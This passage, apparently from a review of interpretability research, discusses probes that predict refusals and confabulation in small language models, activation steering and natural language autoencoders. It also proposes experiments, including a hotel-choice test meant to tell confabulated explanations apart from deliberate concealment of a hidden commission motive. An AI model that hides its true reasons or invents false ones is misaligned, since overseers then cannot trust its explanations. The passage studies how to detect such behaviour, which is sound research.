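Researchers can also look for signs of confabulation in a model's activations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions and trained probes to predict, from the activations just before the first word of each answer, whether the model was about to refuse or give a wrong answer.

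A probe can succeed by using clues in the question, such as a recent year, so Kazei also trained classifiers on the question alone. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point lead for Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from chance variation. The Qwen and Gemma activations therefore contained information about the coming reply that simple classifiers did not extract from the question.

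Kazei then pushed Qwen's activations towards or away from refusal, using 30 questions for each type of original reply:

| Original reply | After a push towards refusing | After a push away from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 30% became refusals | 10% became refusals |
| Refusal | 100% remained refusals | 77% became wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 57% remained correct | 93% remained correct |

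After the push towards refusing, 97% of the replies that had been wrong began with words typical of a refusal, but most still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, produced about as many refusals. The signal seems to control how the reply begins, not whether the model has the fact. Pushing Qwen away from refusing mostly produced wrong answers, which suggests it had not been withholding correct ones.

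Qwen had apparently learned to refuse when a question mentioned a recent date, so the signal doesn't show that it recognised its own ignorance either. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended. It never refused questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award in 1968, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked confabulation and found none. The search may have missed one, because it used a single collection of features that captured only half the variation in the activations. Kazei's explanation is that Qwen tries to answer by default, and that a confabulation is an attempt made without the fact. But earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and that features for familiar names switch off the refusal. A detector built for one model may therefore fail on another.

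### Descriptions of activations in English

A tool that could translate a model's activations into words would make the model's explanations easier to test. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders attempt this with two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recreated activation is close to the original.

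Researchers measure success by the fraction of variation that the reconstructions recover:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the versions for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

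Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect score would show only that a description identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer, given one of Haiku's activations during the sum, wrote "an addition with final digits 6 and 9, where the model is carrying the 1". The digits might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about carrying could be false without lowering the score much, and could even raise it if the words moved the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

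Anthropic's tests fit this argument. Removing true claims about the input text from the descriptions hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The tests covered only claims about the text, which researchers can check by reading it. The claims that matter for confabulation are about what the model was doing, and these are harder to check. The verbalizer is a language model and could invent an explanation for another model's behaviour, much as the split-brain patient's left hemisphere did for the hand it did not control.

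The tool can still be useful. In one case, its descriptions of activations at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. This is much better evidence of a plan than the description alone, because the researchers altered the model's state and observed the result. Šekrst and Geld propose running such checks routinely and reporting untested claims about an activation's role separately, as hypotheses.

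### A test for confabulation

None of these measures shows by itself that a model filled a gap. A better experiment would create the gap and control the true cause. Imagine a travel assistant that has to choose between two hotels, the Harbour and the Station. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. They give the model a private note about the traveller. In some runs it mentions an allergy to feathers, and in others a wheelchair. The Harbour is the only suitable hotel in both cases. In a few runs, the note asks for a pool, which only the Station has, to check that the note really controls the choice.
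2. The model replies with the hotel's name and nothing else.
3. The researchers make two copies of the conversation. One keeps the note, and the other loses it along with everything the network computed from it.
4. They ask both copies what decided the choice, adding that "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
5. They repeat each version many times and compare the replies.

Without the note, the allergy and wheelchair runs contain exactly the same text, so the explanations should not depend on which note the model had read. If they do, some information has leaked and there is no gap to study. If they don't, the possible results are fairly easy to distinguish:

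| Behaviour | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporting | Names the allergy or wheelchair | Admits that it can't tell |
| Confabulation | Names the allergy or wheelchair | Gives a definite reason, such as the sea view |
| General habit of justifying choices | Gives a reason such as the sea view | Gives the same kind of reason |

Suppose that 5% of the replies with the note gave a definite reason that did not match it, while 70% of the replies without the note gave a definite reason of any kind. Losing the note would then account for the difference of about 65 percentage points. A reply without the note that named the allergy should also count, because it could only be a lucky guess.

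Three results would count against confabulation. The model might admit that it could not tell. It might offer the sea view only as a likely reason, which would be an honest inference. Or it might give false reasons just as often when it could read the note, which would mean that the missing information was not the cause. Researchers should also ask some questions that both copies can answer from the visible text. If a model answered "I can't tell" to those too, it might only be refusing more often, as Kazei's models did after a push, rather than recognising that information was missing.

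Testing for deception needs a separate condition. In some runs, the note could include the fact that the Harbour pays the assistant's owner a commission, along with an instruction to choose on that basis. If the model correctly reported allergies and wheelchairs when those were the reasons, but gave the sea view as its reason when it was really the commission, concealment would be more likely than confabulation, because the true reason was still in its context.

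Experimenters could also tell the copy that lacks the note that someone has deleted its earlier notes. If it then stops inventing reasons, it had probably assumed the remaining text was complete. If it continues, its behaviour is closer to that of HW, who kept to his account after the interviewer told him what the records showed.

Finally, two outside models could read the conversation without the note and predict the tested model's explanation. If they also suggested the sea view, ordinary knowledge about hotels would probably be enough to produce that explanation. If the tested model kept giving a reason they had not predicted, researchers could trace that reason through its activations.

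### A test for a disrupted self-model

The matching test for a self-model should compare an agent's predictions with what happens, as in the robot experiments. It should also compare the agent's claims with its bookings, which could have helped show whether Claudius was only playing a role. For example, the test could use two identical copies of an office agent that can book a courier but cannot carry anything. One copy has a conversation in which colleagues treat it as a person and discuss its clothes, while the other has an equally long conversation about stock.

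The tester then asks both copies to get a parcel to another floor, and each has to make a plan and predict whether it will arrive. If the first copy booked nobody to carry the parcel and still predicted that it would arrive, that copy would be relying on a false model of its abilities.

The researchers should also ask each copy to plan the same delivery for another software agent with the same tools. If the first copy forgot the courier in that plan too, it might have misunderstood how deliveries work. If it booked a courier for the other agent but not for itself, the error would be about its own abilities.

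The tester should then tell the agent that its parcel never arrived. If the agent books a courier the next time, it has corrected its plan, though it might still describe itself as having a body. If it keeps promising to carry parcels after several failures, the disruption is more serious.
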